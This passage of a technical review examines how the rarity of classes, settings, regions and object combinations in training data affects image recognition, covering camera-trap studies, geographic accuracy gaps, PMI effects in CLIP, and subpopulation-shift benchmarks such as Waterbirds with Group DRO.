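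A network can also learn to rely on features that the few examples of a rare class share by chance. If all the training pictures of speedboats show open sea, the network can learn to recognise the sea instead of the boat. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* that this happens more in rare classes because their few pictures tend to share a setting. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100 and another on a long-tailed version, then compared activation maps, which show the parts of a picture that contribute most to a class's score. The two networks' maps were very similar for common classes and much less similar for rare ones.

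The comparison is at most suggestive, because a map that differs from the reference doesn't necessarily highlight the background, and a network trained on fewer pictures could differ for other reasons. In the same experiment, when a picture showed a rare class, the long-tailed network's map for the most likely common class resembled the reference more than its map for the correct class did. Both maps come from the same features and differ only in how the last layer weights them. So the network had often learned features that responded to the object, but the last layer failed to use them for the rare class.

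Wan and colleagues then trained networks to make the maps of rare classes more like those of common ones. Adding this training to five existing methods designed for long-tailed data raised their accuracy on rare classes in ImageNet-LT by 1.4 to 3.8 points. Before the addition, the methods' accuracy gaps between common and rare classes ranged from 29 to 39 points, so the reliance on background that this training removes explains little of the gap.

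The gap was much smaller when the network started from CLIP. Three methods that fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet-LT scored 76 to 81% on common classes and 69 to 73% on rare ones, a gap of 7 to 8 points. The comparison isn't entirely fair because CLIP uses a different kind of network and its web data contained many more pictures of the rare classes. But the labelled pictures were spread just as unevenly across classes as before, so most of the earlier gap of 29 to 39 points must come from what a network fails to learn when it trains only on those pictures.

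## Does the frequency of settings and combinations matter too?

A model may fail on a common object in a rare setting, but settings are harder to count than classes. Captions seldom describe the background, and no standard list of settings exists. Most studies have therefore relied on information recorded with each picture, such as which camera took it or which country it came from.

### Animals at unfamiliar camera sites

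A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes a picture when movement or heat triggers it, so the background hardly changes between pictures and no photographer chooses the shot. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 pictures from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest, labelled with 15 kinds of animal. They trained a network on pictures that ten of the cameras took on even days, then tested it on pictures from the same cameras on odd days and on pictures from nine other cameras. All the cameras were in one region, so the species were the same and the overall mix of animals was similar.

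| What the network saw | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 |
| picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 |

Cropping out most of the background halved the percentage-point gap in error between training sites and new sites, but the error was still more than twice as high at new sites. The crops kept a little background, and lighting and viewing angle also differed between cameras.

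Adding pictures from the same cameras soon stopped improving accuracy at new sites. When Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of the pictures from each training site, accuracy on cropped animals at new sites was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%. Going from two training sites to ten didn't help much either, though they expected that far more than ten would. They also fitted lines to each species' error and estimated that a model needs 10,000 training examples of a species to do as well at new sites as it does at familiar ones with 500. That factor of 20 is very rough and less informative than the experiment. The lines fitted loosely (the average r² was 0.26), and the whole training set had only 13,553 pictures, so 10,000 examples of one species must be near or beyond the limit of the data.

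Each site in this experiment is either in the training data or not, so the experiment can't measure how accuracy rises as a setting becomes more common. *WildIng* (2026) combines the experiment's pictures with camera-trap pictures from the Serengeti to test whether wildlife models trained in one region work in another.

### Unusual viewpoints

In one of the mistakes that Beery and colleagues show, the network labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon, with a confidence of 0.84. This is only one picture, but ObjectNet provides a larger test, for which people photographed household objects at unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a family of image-text models from Google. A small version scored 74.5% on ObjectNet and 79.1% on ImageNet, and a larger one scored 86.2% on ObjectNet and 84.3% on ImageNet.

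ObjectNet has fewer classes than ImageNet, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a good recent model can clearly recognize objects from odd angles. The angles may still lower its accuracy. To measure that effect, one would need to know how often each viewpoint occurs in the training data and then break down the scores by viewpoint.

### Household objects from poorer countries

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household items from homes around the world, with each family's income recorded. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) used it to test five commercial recognition services and one network trained on public data. Their version covered 264 homes in 54 countries, and they kept 117 classes. Human judges marked a system correct if any of its first five guesses matched the label.

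All six systems did worse on objects from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500, and about 15 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. The systems' guesses for a bar of soap in Nepal included "food", "cheese" and "bread", while their guesses for a British family's soap, which was by a sink, included bathroom-related labels. DeVries and colleagues suggest that objects of the same class look different in poorer homes and appear in unfamiliar places, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom.

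Homes differ in many ways at once, so later researchers collected more uniform pictures. For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid people in six world regions to photograph 40 kinds of object in good light, with the object filling at least a quarter of the frame. The resulting 61,940 pictures were spread about evenly over classes and regions. A CLIP model recognised 85.8% of the objects from Europe and 78.7% of those from Africa. The gap between regions was much wider for some classes. CLIP recognised about 95% of stoves from the Americas and 67% of those from East Asia, and about 88% of fences from Europe and 60% of those from Africa.

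### Is it the rarity of the place?

DeVries and colleagues showed that older datasets such as ImageNet contained few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and proposed this as a cause of the gaps. The web datasets have the same skew. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to infer the country from place names in captions that mention one of 20 common things, such as a house or a road. Of the English captions that named a place, 48% were from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, 3.8% from African countries and 1.8% from South American countries.

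These shares don't closely match CLIP's accuracy. In the GeoDE results, the Americas ranked second to Europe, with 84.4% accuracy, although those pictures came mostly from Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. East Asia ranked second to last, at 79.9%, yet Asia as a whole had 16.7% of the captions in LAION's English subset that named a place. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's training data is private, the two studies divide up the world differently, and more than half of the captions name no place. But the mismatch is consistent with the stove example. A kitchen in Bogotá may look more like one in Madrid or Chicago than a kitchen in Seoul does, in which case the model has plenty of relevant examples from elsewhere. Accuracy should depend on how often the training data shows similar-looking objects in similar surroundings, which a country's share measures only indirectly.

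The number of pictures of a country is also a poor measure of their variety. Basu and colleagues found that Norway appears more often than Mexico in the LAION data, but its pictures are less diverse and mostly show mountains, scenery and bridges. Adding more pictures like these would not help a model recognize Norwegian stoves.

### The gaps today

The problem has become much smaller on GeoDE, where the CLIP model averaged 82.8% and the SigLIP 2 models range from 90.6% to 95.7%. It remains large on Dollar Street, where the best SigLIP 2 model scores 57.2%. The accuracy gap between the income levels where a SigLIP 2 model does best and worst is 28 to 33 points, almost the same as the 29 to 32 points for the earlier SigLIP models.

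*DINOv3* (2025), on an image model from Meta that learns without captions, reports a 23% drop from the highest income group to the lowest. Its relative gap between Europe and Africa was over 14%, down from over 17% for the previous version. According to *STAMP* (2026), which tries to predict how well models will do on unfamiliar data, the models that its method ranks highest gain more accuracy on richer homes than on poorer ones. (Training on 100 billion examples has brought gains on tests of cultural diversity, a subject of *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025).)

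The income gap has not necessarily tripled since 2019, because the two tests differed. DeVries and colleagues allowed five guesses and had people judge them, while SigLIP 2 had to choose one ImageNet class name. Some of the errors are also questionable. In Dollar Street, a straw mat can be labeled "bed" because the family sleeps on it, and a pot that keeps food cool can count as a refrigerator. A model that answers "straw mat" gets no credit. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) describes new labels that record both what each object is and what people use it for. With the old labels, part of the income gap comes from differences in naming, and training on more pictures of poor homes would fix that part only if their captions called the mat a bed.

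### Pointwise mutual information

Combinations of objects are easier to count than settings, but the raw number of pictures showing both objects isn't a good measure of how unusual a combination is. Two rare objects seldom appear together even if they belong together. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the actual number with the number expected by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ] = log [ N · f_ab / (f_a · f_b) ]

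N is the number of captions, f_a and f_b are the numbers of captions that mention concepts a and b, and f_ab is the number that mention both. PMI is zero when the two concepts occur together as often as expected by chance, positive when they occur together more often, and negative when they occur together less often. The counts below are invented, and the PMI calculations use N = 400 million and natural logarithms.

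| Pair | First concept | Second concept | Both | Expected by chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keyboard, computer mouse | 200,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 50 | log 400 ≈ 6.0 |
| keyboard, jellyfish | 200,000 | 40,000 | 1 | 20 | log 0.05 ≈ −3.0 |
| ocarina, panpipes | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 0.005 | log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 |

An ocarina and panpipes appear together in only five captions, but that is a thousand times as many as expected by chance, so the pair has the highest PMI in the table. Keyboards and jellyfish are both common, and the PMI of that pair is low.

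### Objects in unexpected company

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of word pairs in LAION-400M's captions, which measures how much more often two words appear together than chance would predict. They used only words that appeared more than 10,000 times, so no single word was very rare. From these they chose 200,000 pairs in which one word named an ImageNet class and the other named something to show with it. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and an image generator made a picture from the caption. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M was then tested on identifying the ImageNet object in each picture.

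Qu and Xie's PMI values are all negative and need converting, because they divided the counts by the number of distinct words and word pairs instead of the number of captions. With V distinct words there are about V²/2 pairs, so V cancels out, leaving log [2 · f_ab / (f_a · f_b)], where f is a count. For a pair that occurs as often as chance predicts, this equals log (2/N), or about −19.1, where N is the number of captions (ignoring a small correction they added for zero counts). "Breakfast" and "banana", at −17.9, occur together about three times as often as chance predicts. "Butter" and "music speaker", at −23.8, occur together about a hundredth as often as chance predicts. The shift of log (2/N) is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect the correlations.

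CLIP recognised a banana at breakfast, but it mistook a music speaker with butter melting on it for a joystick and a nautilus shell on a corral fence for a night snake. Across all the pictures, accuracy correlated at r = 0.97 with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two concepts occur together than chance would predict. Accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5% of pictures with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. This gap was only slightly smaller for the largest of four CLIP models (13.4 points) than for the smallest (14.8 points).

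As with single concepts, the correlation is this high only because it is calculated from averages. If PMI were roughly normally distributed, a 14-point gap between the extremes would mean about 3.4 points per standard deviation, and the correlation across individual pictures would be around 0.07.

Flaws in the generated pictures could also cause errors, since an image generator may draw a speaker badly when it has to put butter on it. Qu and Xie checked examples and found them realistic, but they acknowledge the risk. Their second test largely avoids it by using real ImageNet photographs. They pasted a small picture of another object, at most a tenth of the photograph's size, at a random spot in each one. Accuracy still correlated with PMI (r = 0.75), with a gap of 10 points between the top and bottom 5% by PMI.

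### Why company should matter

With unlimited data, CLIP's similarity score for picture x and text y would approach log [P(x | y) / P(x)], which removes the advantage of common classes but not the influence of companions. Suppose a picture contains evidence from the object itself, o, and from a companion, b, and that the two are independent once the class is known. Then the score of class y is

log P(o | y) + log [P(b | y) / P(b)] + a constant shared by all classes

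and the middle term is exactly PMI(y, b). A classifier that has learned the training data perfectly will therefore add the PMI of the companion to each class's score. If butter occurs with speakers a hundredth as often as chance predicts and with joysticks a tenth as often (the second figure is invented), the butter favours "joystick" by 10 to 1, and the speaker itself has to outweigh that.

Relying on co-occurrence makes sense for ordinary web pictures, where a grey blob next to a keyboard probably is a mouse, but it causes errors when someone combines objects at random. Qu and Xie conclude that CLIP depends on co-occurrence "rather than an understanding of the individual concepts", which goes too far. They describe the 14-point gap as a relative difference of 30%, so CLIP must still have recognised at least a third of the objects in the least likely combinations, choosing from ImageNet's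 thousand classes.

### Fine-tuning and LLaVA

Qu and Xie tried to remove the effect by fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet's training pictures with companions pasted into them. On new pasted pictures, the gap shrank from 10 points to 1. On the generated pictures, however, the model did hardly better than one fine-tuned on unedited photographs. Perhaps it learned to ignore cut-outs, which have sharp edges and don't match the light around them. Ignoring cut-outs doesn't help with a generated picture, where the butter on the speaker is part of the scene.

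They also tested LLaVA-1.5, the multimodal language model whose answers depended strongly on how often its training text named a class. They trained a version that used a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M as its image network, and calculated the average PMI of the words in each question and its correct answer.

| Questions | Image network | Correlation with PMI | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| about text in pictures (TextVQA) | LAION CLIP | 0.70 | 15 |
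| about text in pictures (TextVQA) | OpenAI CLIP | 0.76 | 10 |
| open-ended (VQAv2) | LAION CLIP | 0.62 | 15 |
| open-ended (VQAv2) | OpenAI CLIP | 0.73 | 13 |
| yes or no (VQAv2) | LAION CLIP | 0.80 | 4 |

Replacing the smallest CLIP model with the largest narrowed the three LAION gaps by 0.7 to 1.8 points.

Qu and Xie attribute the pattern to the image network, but the language model could also produce it. Its training text often mentions bananas with breakfast, so it can guess likely answers without relying much on the image. Questions with unusual word pairs may also be harder. When the correct answer was "yes", LLaVA was more likely to give it if the words in the question had a high PMI (r = 0.77), which fits guessing rather well. Asking the same questions with a blank picture would show how much of the pattern comes from the words alone. Models with newer image networks may also differ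 from LLaVA-1.5.

### Finding scenes with unseen combinations

Wiedemer and colleagues judge CLIP much more favourably. They tested image search, where the model has to find the picture for a caption or the caption for a picture, in two collections of 1,000 and 5,000 photographs. For each training dataset, they picked out the test examples whose objects had all appeared in the training data but never all in the same example. A search succeeded if the right match was among the first ten results.

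When CLIP searched for pictures by caption, it did about as well on these unseen combinations as on the others. When it searched for captions by picture, it did slightly worse on them, though still well. Success rose with a single number, the geometric mean of the frequencies of the objects in the example:

f_avg = (f₁ · f₂ · … · f_n)^(1/n)

Two objects with counts of 1,000,000 and 100 have a geometric mean of 10,000, the same as two objects with counts of 10,000 each. The counts are multiplied because a search for two objects can work like two searches in a row, one for each object, in which case the chance of success is the product of the two separate chances. The relation held for CLIP models of different kinds and sizes, including one trained on synthetic pictures. It flattened only where the best models were near 100%.

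Wiedemer and colleagues take this to mean that CLIP learns each object separately and can recombine them, with the rare objects as the bottleneck. In the formula, though, ten times as many pictures of the common object help exactly as much as ten times as many of the rare one. The rare object is the bottleneck only in the sense that multiplying its count by ten takes far fewer new pictures, 900 if it starts with 100, compared with nine million for a common object that starts with one million.

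An "unseen" combination can also be less new than the word suggests. An example with a table, a cup, a laptop and a dog counts as unseen if the four never appeared together, even if laptops often appear next to cups in the data. A training pair is also counted as showing all four only if the caption mentions every object and the tagging software detects every one. If each object independently had a 50% chance of passing both tests, the count would include only one in sixteen of the training pairs that really show all four. This probably helps explain why 89 to 98% of the examples were counted as unseen when the search started from a picture, where background objects make the lists long, against 17 to 44% when it started from a caption.

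### Can both findings be true?

Both results can largely hold, because the two tests use accompanying objects in opposite ways. In Qu and Xie's test, the right answer is "music speaker", so the butter is only a distraction. In a search for "butter melting on a music speaker", the caption mentions the butter, so it helps to identify the picture. An odd combination can even make the search easier, since a collection of 5,000 photographs is unlikely to contain a second speaker covered in butter. CLIP can also rank several wrong pictures above the right one and still succeed, because the search allows ten results.

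The two studies also tested different kinds of combinations. Wiedemer and colleagues used real photographs, which mostly show things that belong together. Many pairs of objects are missing from the training data by chance, so a missing pair isn't necessarily unusual. Many of the unseen combinations in these photographs probably consist of pairs with an ordinary or even high PMI. Qu and Xie, by contrast, deliberately included pairs that hardly anybody would photograph.

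The remaining disagreement is whether PMI still matters for a whole scene after accounting for the frequency of each object. Wiedemer and colleagues didn't include PMI in their prediction, and their test contains few truly strange pairs that could reveal its effect.

A fairly cheap experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would photograph a few dozen common objects, each with the same ten or twenty companions, some expected and some bizarre, on the same tables and in the same light. Real photographs would take the image generator out of the question, and each object would serve as its own control. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M would then do two tasks with the same pictures: name the main object, and find the picture from a caption that mentions both. The search would have to include pictures of the speaker without butter and of butter on other things, so that finding one of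 the two objects wasn't enough. For each task, one would fit

log-odds of success = a + b · log f₁ + c · log f₂ + d · PMI

If d were clearly positive for naming and close to zero for search, the difference between the tasks would explain the conflict. If d were positive for both, the explanation would be that Wiedemer and colleagues' scenes were too ordinary to show the effect.

Even then, d would be a correlation, and butter may differ from other companions in ways unrelated to its frequency. Testing for causation would require editing the training data. One could remove the examples that show keyboards with mice, replace them with examples that show either one alone, and retrain CLIP. Each object's count would stay the same and only the PMI would change, so any loss in recognising a keyboard beside a mouse would come from the missing combination. A model the size of those trained on CC-12M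 would probably be large enough if several hundred pairs were edited at once to average out the noise. Some benchmarks change the proportions of objects and backgrounds in a similar way, though usually with only a few groups.

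## What do subpopulation shift benchmarks show?

Benchmarks for subpopulation shift sort pictures into groups, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and make some groups much more common in the test data than in the training data. Their builders know each picture's group, so they can measure accuracy on a rare setting without guessing the setting from captions.

### A change in the mixture

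Let P_g be the distribution of pictures and labels within group g. The training and test data are mixtures of the same groups with different shares, π_g and β_g:

P_train = Σ_g π_g · P_g

P_test = Σ_g β_g · P_g

Waterbirds on land look the same in both, but there are more or fewer of them. If a model's accuracy on group g is A_g, the new shares change its average accuracy by

Σ_g (β_g − π_g) · A_g

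*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) contains a similar analysis for tabular data. Subpopulation shift harms a model's performance when it makes groups on which the model does badly more common, but has no effect if the model does equally well on every group.

Worst-group accuracy is the smallest of the group accuracies A_g. Average accuracy is a weighted average of these, so it can't fall below the smallest one, whatever each group's share of the test set.

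### Waterbirds

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, the best-known benchmark of this kind. Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all others count as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training data, 95% of each kind of bird is on the matching background. The test data splits each kind evenly between water and land backgrounds, so it tests how well models recognize common objects in settings where those objects rarely appeared in training.

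An ordinarily trained network had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The table illustrates how both can be true by assigning the 60.0% to the smallest group. The accuracies for the other three groups are invented to match the average.

| Group | Training pictures | Share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.5% |
| waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 95.0% |
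| landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 80.0% |
| waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 60.0% |

(The smallest size comes from Sagawa and colleagues and the largest from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*. The other two follow from the 95% split.)

Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training data when they calculate average accuracy, so a network that got every waterbird on land wrong would lose only 1.2 points. If all four groups counted equally, the average in the table would be 83.6%.

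### Group DRO

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which 56 pictures out of 4,795 contribute very little. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) instead looks for the network weights θ that make the loss of the worst group as small as possible:

min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

Here L_g is the average loss on group g. The algorithm gives each group an importance q_g. At each training step, it multiplies q_g by exp(η · L_g), where η is a small constant, and rescales the importances so that they sum to 1. It then adjusts the network with each group's loss weighted by q_g. With η = 0.01, if one group's loss stays higher than another's by 1, its importance relative to the other group grows by about 1% per step, or by a factor of 2.7 over 100 steps. The method needs a group label for every training picture, but not for new pictures.

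Large networks can fit every training picture, and then even the worst group has a training loss near zero, which leaves Group DRO with nothing to prioritise. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also held the networks back, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping after one pass through the data. These are their Waterbirds results:

| Restraint | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
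|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| one pass | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

When regularization keeps a network from fitting every picture, ordinary training does much worse on rare groups, because they affect the average error least. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that Group DRO does no better than ordinary training without extra regularization. That was true on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group. But on Waterbirds, Group DRO scored 17 points higher than ordinary training on the worst group, even with standard settings.

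Models also overfit more to small groups. With Group DRO and the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test pictures than on training pictures for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant. The added term is about eight times as large for a group of 56 pictures as for a group of 3,498. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

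Drawing training pictures equally often from every group is simpler than Group DRO and gives much of the same benefit. In a comparison with tuned settings, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0% for equal sampling and 91.4% for Group DRO. Average accuracy was 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.5%, respectively. Whether the higher worst-group accuracy justifies the lower average depends on where the model will be used. If waterbirds on land are the worst group for both ordinary training and Group DRO, ordinary training has the higher average until they make up about 12% of the pictures, ten times their share in the training data.

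Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, trained networks on 343 mixtures of the groups in each of four datasets, and many unequal mixtures did about as well as the equal one. They also derived a way to calculate which change in the shares would help most. On a synthetic version of Waterbirds, repeating pictures until the groups were equal barely changed worst-group accuracy (from 37.6% to 36.6%), while repeating them to reach the calculated mixture raised it to 54.1%. Their results for discarding pictures to reach equality can't be right, though, because the reported worst-group accuracy (83.7%) is higher than the average over the groups (77.7%).

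### Natural photographs in varied settings

*MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) uses photographs from Visual Genome, a collection with labels for the objects in each image, instead of pasting birds onto backgrounds. It sorts the pictures of 410 classes into 12,868 overlapping sets, such as "cat with sink" and "dog with surfboard", so it can test rare combinations of objects as well as rare settings.

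In one experiment, Liang and Zou trained a network to tell cats from dogs using pictures in which most cats were indoors and most dogs were outdoors. They reduced the share of outdoor cats and indoor dogs while keeping the training set at 1,700 pictures, and used a balanced test set.

| Minority share | Minority pictures | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
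| 12% | 204 | 84.0% | 71.5% | 70.1% |
| 6% | 102 | 82.3% | 70.1% | 71.5% |
| 1% | 17 | 75.9% | 56.2% | 57.6% |

Halving the minority from 204 pictures to 102 made little difference, but cutting it to 17 lowered accuracy on the worst group by 14 points. The table is much less informative about Group DRO. The test had 576 pictures, so if its four groups were equal in size, each difference between the two methods is only two pictures. The software for "ordinary" training also drew minority pictures more often than their share of the data, as Liang and Zou mention in an appendix, so the baseline already partly corrected for the imbalance.

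A harder experiment tested networks only on dogs with shelves, a setting absent from the training data. The cats in the training images were on sofas and beds. Accuracy was 84.4% when the training dogs were with cabinets and beds, but 24.0% when they were with boats and surfboards. Guessing would give 50%, so the network trained on dogs with boats and surfboards had presumably learned to treat furniture as a sign of a cat. Group DRO raised its accuracy only slightly, to 26.4%.

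*NICO++* (2022) describes a collection in which every class appears in the same settings, including grass, water and dim light, so it mainly tests rare settings. Yang and colleagues used a version with 60 classes and six settings. If a combination of class and setting had fewer than 75 pictures, they removed it from the training data but kept it for validation and testing. Worst-group accuracy was 35.0% with ordinary training and 31.1% with Group DRO.

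These low scores partly reflect the large number of groups. If a model's true accuracy were 80% on each of the 360 combinations, and each combination had 50 test pictures, the worst measured score would typically be about 62% by chance alone. Some test groups must have fewer than 50 pictures, because two methods scored exactly 33.3% in all three runs, which is impossible with 50.

### Subtypes missing from the training data

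In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) tested the extreme case of rarity, in which a subtype is absent from training. They merged ImageNet classes into broader ones, such as "bear" or "fence", and randomly assigned the original classes to either training or testing. A network might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognise a Dalmatian as a dog. Because π_g in the formula is zero for every tested group, no reweighting of the training pictures can help.

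Accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases. Retraining only the last layer on the new subtypes recovered much of the loss, so the features were partly usable. Training the whole network on those subtypes worked better.

Santurkar and colleagues also tested people, who saw examples from two unnamed broad classes and then sorted pictures of new subtypes. People were only slightly less accurate on new subtypes than on familiar ones. The networks were more accurate than people on familiar subtypes but less accurate on new ones. The comparison favours people, because they had already seen many of the "new" subtypes, such as Dalmatians, outside the study.

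### Data from practice

WILDS, which Koh and colleagues published in 2021, collects datasets from practical applications, including hospital images and camera-trap photos. In its CivilComments dataset, a model must classify online comments as toxic or not. The comments are grouped by whether they mention any of eight identities, such as "female" or "Muslim". A comment from a common class that mentions a rarely mentioned identity is like an image of a common class in a rare setting. In the data that Yang and colleagues used, the smallest group had 1,003 of 148,304 training comments, and accuracy on the worst-performing group was 63.2% with ordinary training.

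One image benchmark uses CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford that isn't part of WILDS, and groups the X-rays by the patient's race and sex and by whether they show any illness. The smallest group has 506 of the 167,093 X-rays. The benchmark combines a rare class with rare kinds of patient.

### Four types of shift

Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, which took over 10,000 trained models. They describe a picture x by its core features c, which identify the class y, and its attributes a, such as the background. Bayes' rule then gives

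P(y | x) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] · [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] · P(y)

The middle factor works much like PMI, and the last factor is the bias towards common classes. In a spurious correlation, an attribute such as water is associated with one class in the training data but not in the test data. Attribute imbalance means that some attributes are rare in training, and class imbalance means that some classes are rare. In attribute generalisation, a model must handle attributes that are missing from the training data.

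Yang and colleagues then balanced the groups when training either the features or the last layer, and measured how much worst-group accuracy changed relative to ordinary training. When they had no attribute labels, they balanced classes instead.

| Type of shift | What is rare | Features balanced | Last layer balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| spurious correlation | a class in a particular setting | −0.3 | +8.1 |
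| attribute imbalance | a setting or subtype | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| class imbalance | a class | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| attribute generalisation | a setting or subtype, absent in training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

As with rare classes, rebalancing the last layer can't make up for features the model didn't learn, such as those for a setting missing from the training data.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy on eight of the datasets. DFR trains a network normally and then retrains its last layer on a balanced set of validation images.

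| Dataset | Smallest training group | Ordinary | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 (from BREEDS) | 0 | 27.7% | 31.1% | 26.3% |
| NICO++ | 0 | 35.0% | 31.1% | 38.0% |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 69.1% | 73.1% | 89.0% |
| MetaShift | 196 | 82.1% | 83.1% | 81.4% |
| CheXpert | 506 | 41.7% | 74.7% | 75.8% |
| CivilComments (text) | 1,003 | 63.2% | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| CelebA | 1,387 | 57.6% | 68.3% | 73.7% |
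| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 7,846 | 68.6% | 67.4% | 67.1% |

The size of the smallest group predicts accuracy poorly across datasets, because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. Models trained in the ordinary way score higher on MetaShift than on the other datasets, even though its smallest group has only 196 pictures.

Group DRO had no attribute labels in these runs, so it could only compare classes. It still gained 33 points on CheXpert, which suggests that the main problem there was bias towards the common class. On Waterbirds, it reached 73.1%, compared with 91.4% when Sagawa and colleagues gave it the real group labels.

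DFR's 89.0% on Waterbirds is probably due in large part to the validation set. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird in that set evenly between the two backgrounds, so it presumably contains well over a hundred waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set.

Later methods also have trouble with harder shifts. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) reports that Group DRO does very well on an easy version of the Spawrious benchmark. On the hard version, only two variants of the paper's own method exceeded 60% on the worst group.

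### Choosing a model without group labels

Methods that don't use group labels during training usually still need them to choose hyperparameters and decide when to stop training. On six datasets, Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model with the best overall validation accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15 points below the best available. Choosing by the accuracy of the worst class, which requires only class labels, reduced the gap to 1.8 points on average, though it was 5 points on CelebA. Researchers still commonly use group labels to select models, as *ProME* (2026) does.

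Worst-group accuracy can also be a misleading target. A network that predicts "waterbird" more readily will identify more of the waterbirds on land, but more of its "waterbird" predictions will be wrong. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-class precision, which is a serious drawback in medical diagnosis.

### Does pretraining remove the gap?

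Pretraining on more data improves worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues found consistent gains when they replaced ImageNet with the larger ImageNet-21K, and again when they moved to SWAG, which is larger still. But pretraining alone doesn't remove the gap between groups, since the networks that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds still had one despite starting from pretrained weights.

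Pretraining on web data changes which groups are rare. A benchmark such as BREEDS can leave Dalmatians out of its training set, but CLIP has almost certainly seen plenty of them, so the benchmark no longer tests whether such a model can recognise an unseen subtype. Objects that seldom appear on the web should remain difficult, which fits the large gap SigLIP 2 still had in 2025 between Dollar Street images from richer and poorer homes.

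This makes it plausible, but doesn't directly show, that pretraining moves the accuracy gap to groups that are rare in the pretraining data. Some of the Dollar Street gap comes from disputed labels, and nobody counted how often each group appeared in SigLIP 2's training data. A direct test would count the benchmark's groups in an open web collection, train a model on it, and check whether accuracy follows each group's frequency in that collection or in the benchmark's own training set.

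### Are hand-built groups realistic?

Waterbirds includes images that few users will encounter, such as a puffin in a bamboo forest. Its 95% split was a design choice, and a different split could have produced a larger or smaller gap. Santurkar and colleagues warn that synthetic changes to pictures can introduce differences of their own, so they regrouped existing photographs instead.

Severe gaps also appear in unedited photographs. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. Worst-group accuracy with ordinary training was 47.8% in the tuned comparison, lower than on Waterbirds. This suggests that Waterbirds doesn't exaggerate how badly a network can do on a rare group, even though its images may be unrealistic.

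Hand-built groups can miss problems. The definition of subpopulation shift assumes that the mix of pictures within each group stays the same, but in practice it may change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy when the mix of species within a minority group of Waterbirds changed. Broad groups can also hide failures in smaller ones. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) reports that accuracy on CivilComments was only 1.3% lower for comments that mention women than for the rest, but finds evidence of a subgroup, at least 5% of the data, with a drop of more than 5%.

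But group labels don't have to be exact to be useful. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment using Group DRO without the labels for sex. They instead used labels for lipstick, which is related to sex, and for four irrelevant features, such as eyeglasses. Accuracy on the worst of the original groups was 78.9%, compared to 86.7% using the correct labels and 37.8% using ordinary training. Somebody still had to suspect that hair colour and sex were linked in the data, and nobody has checked most concepts in a web collection for such links.

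## Which recognition failures does frequency not predict?

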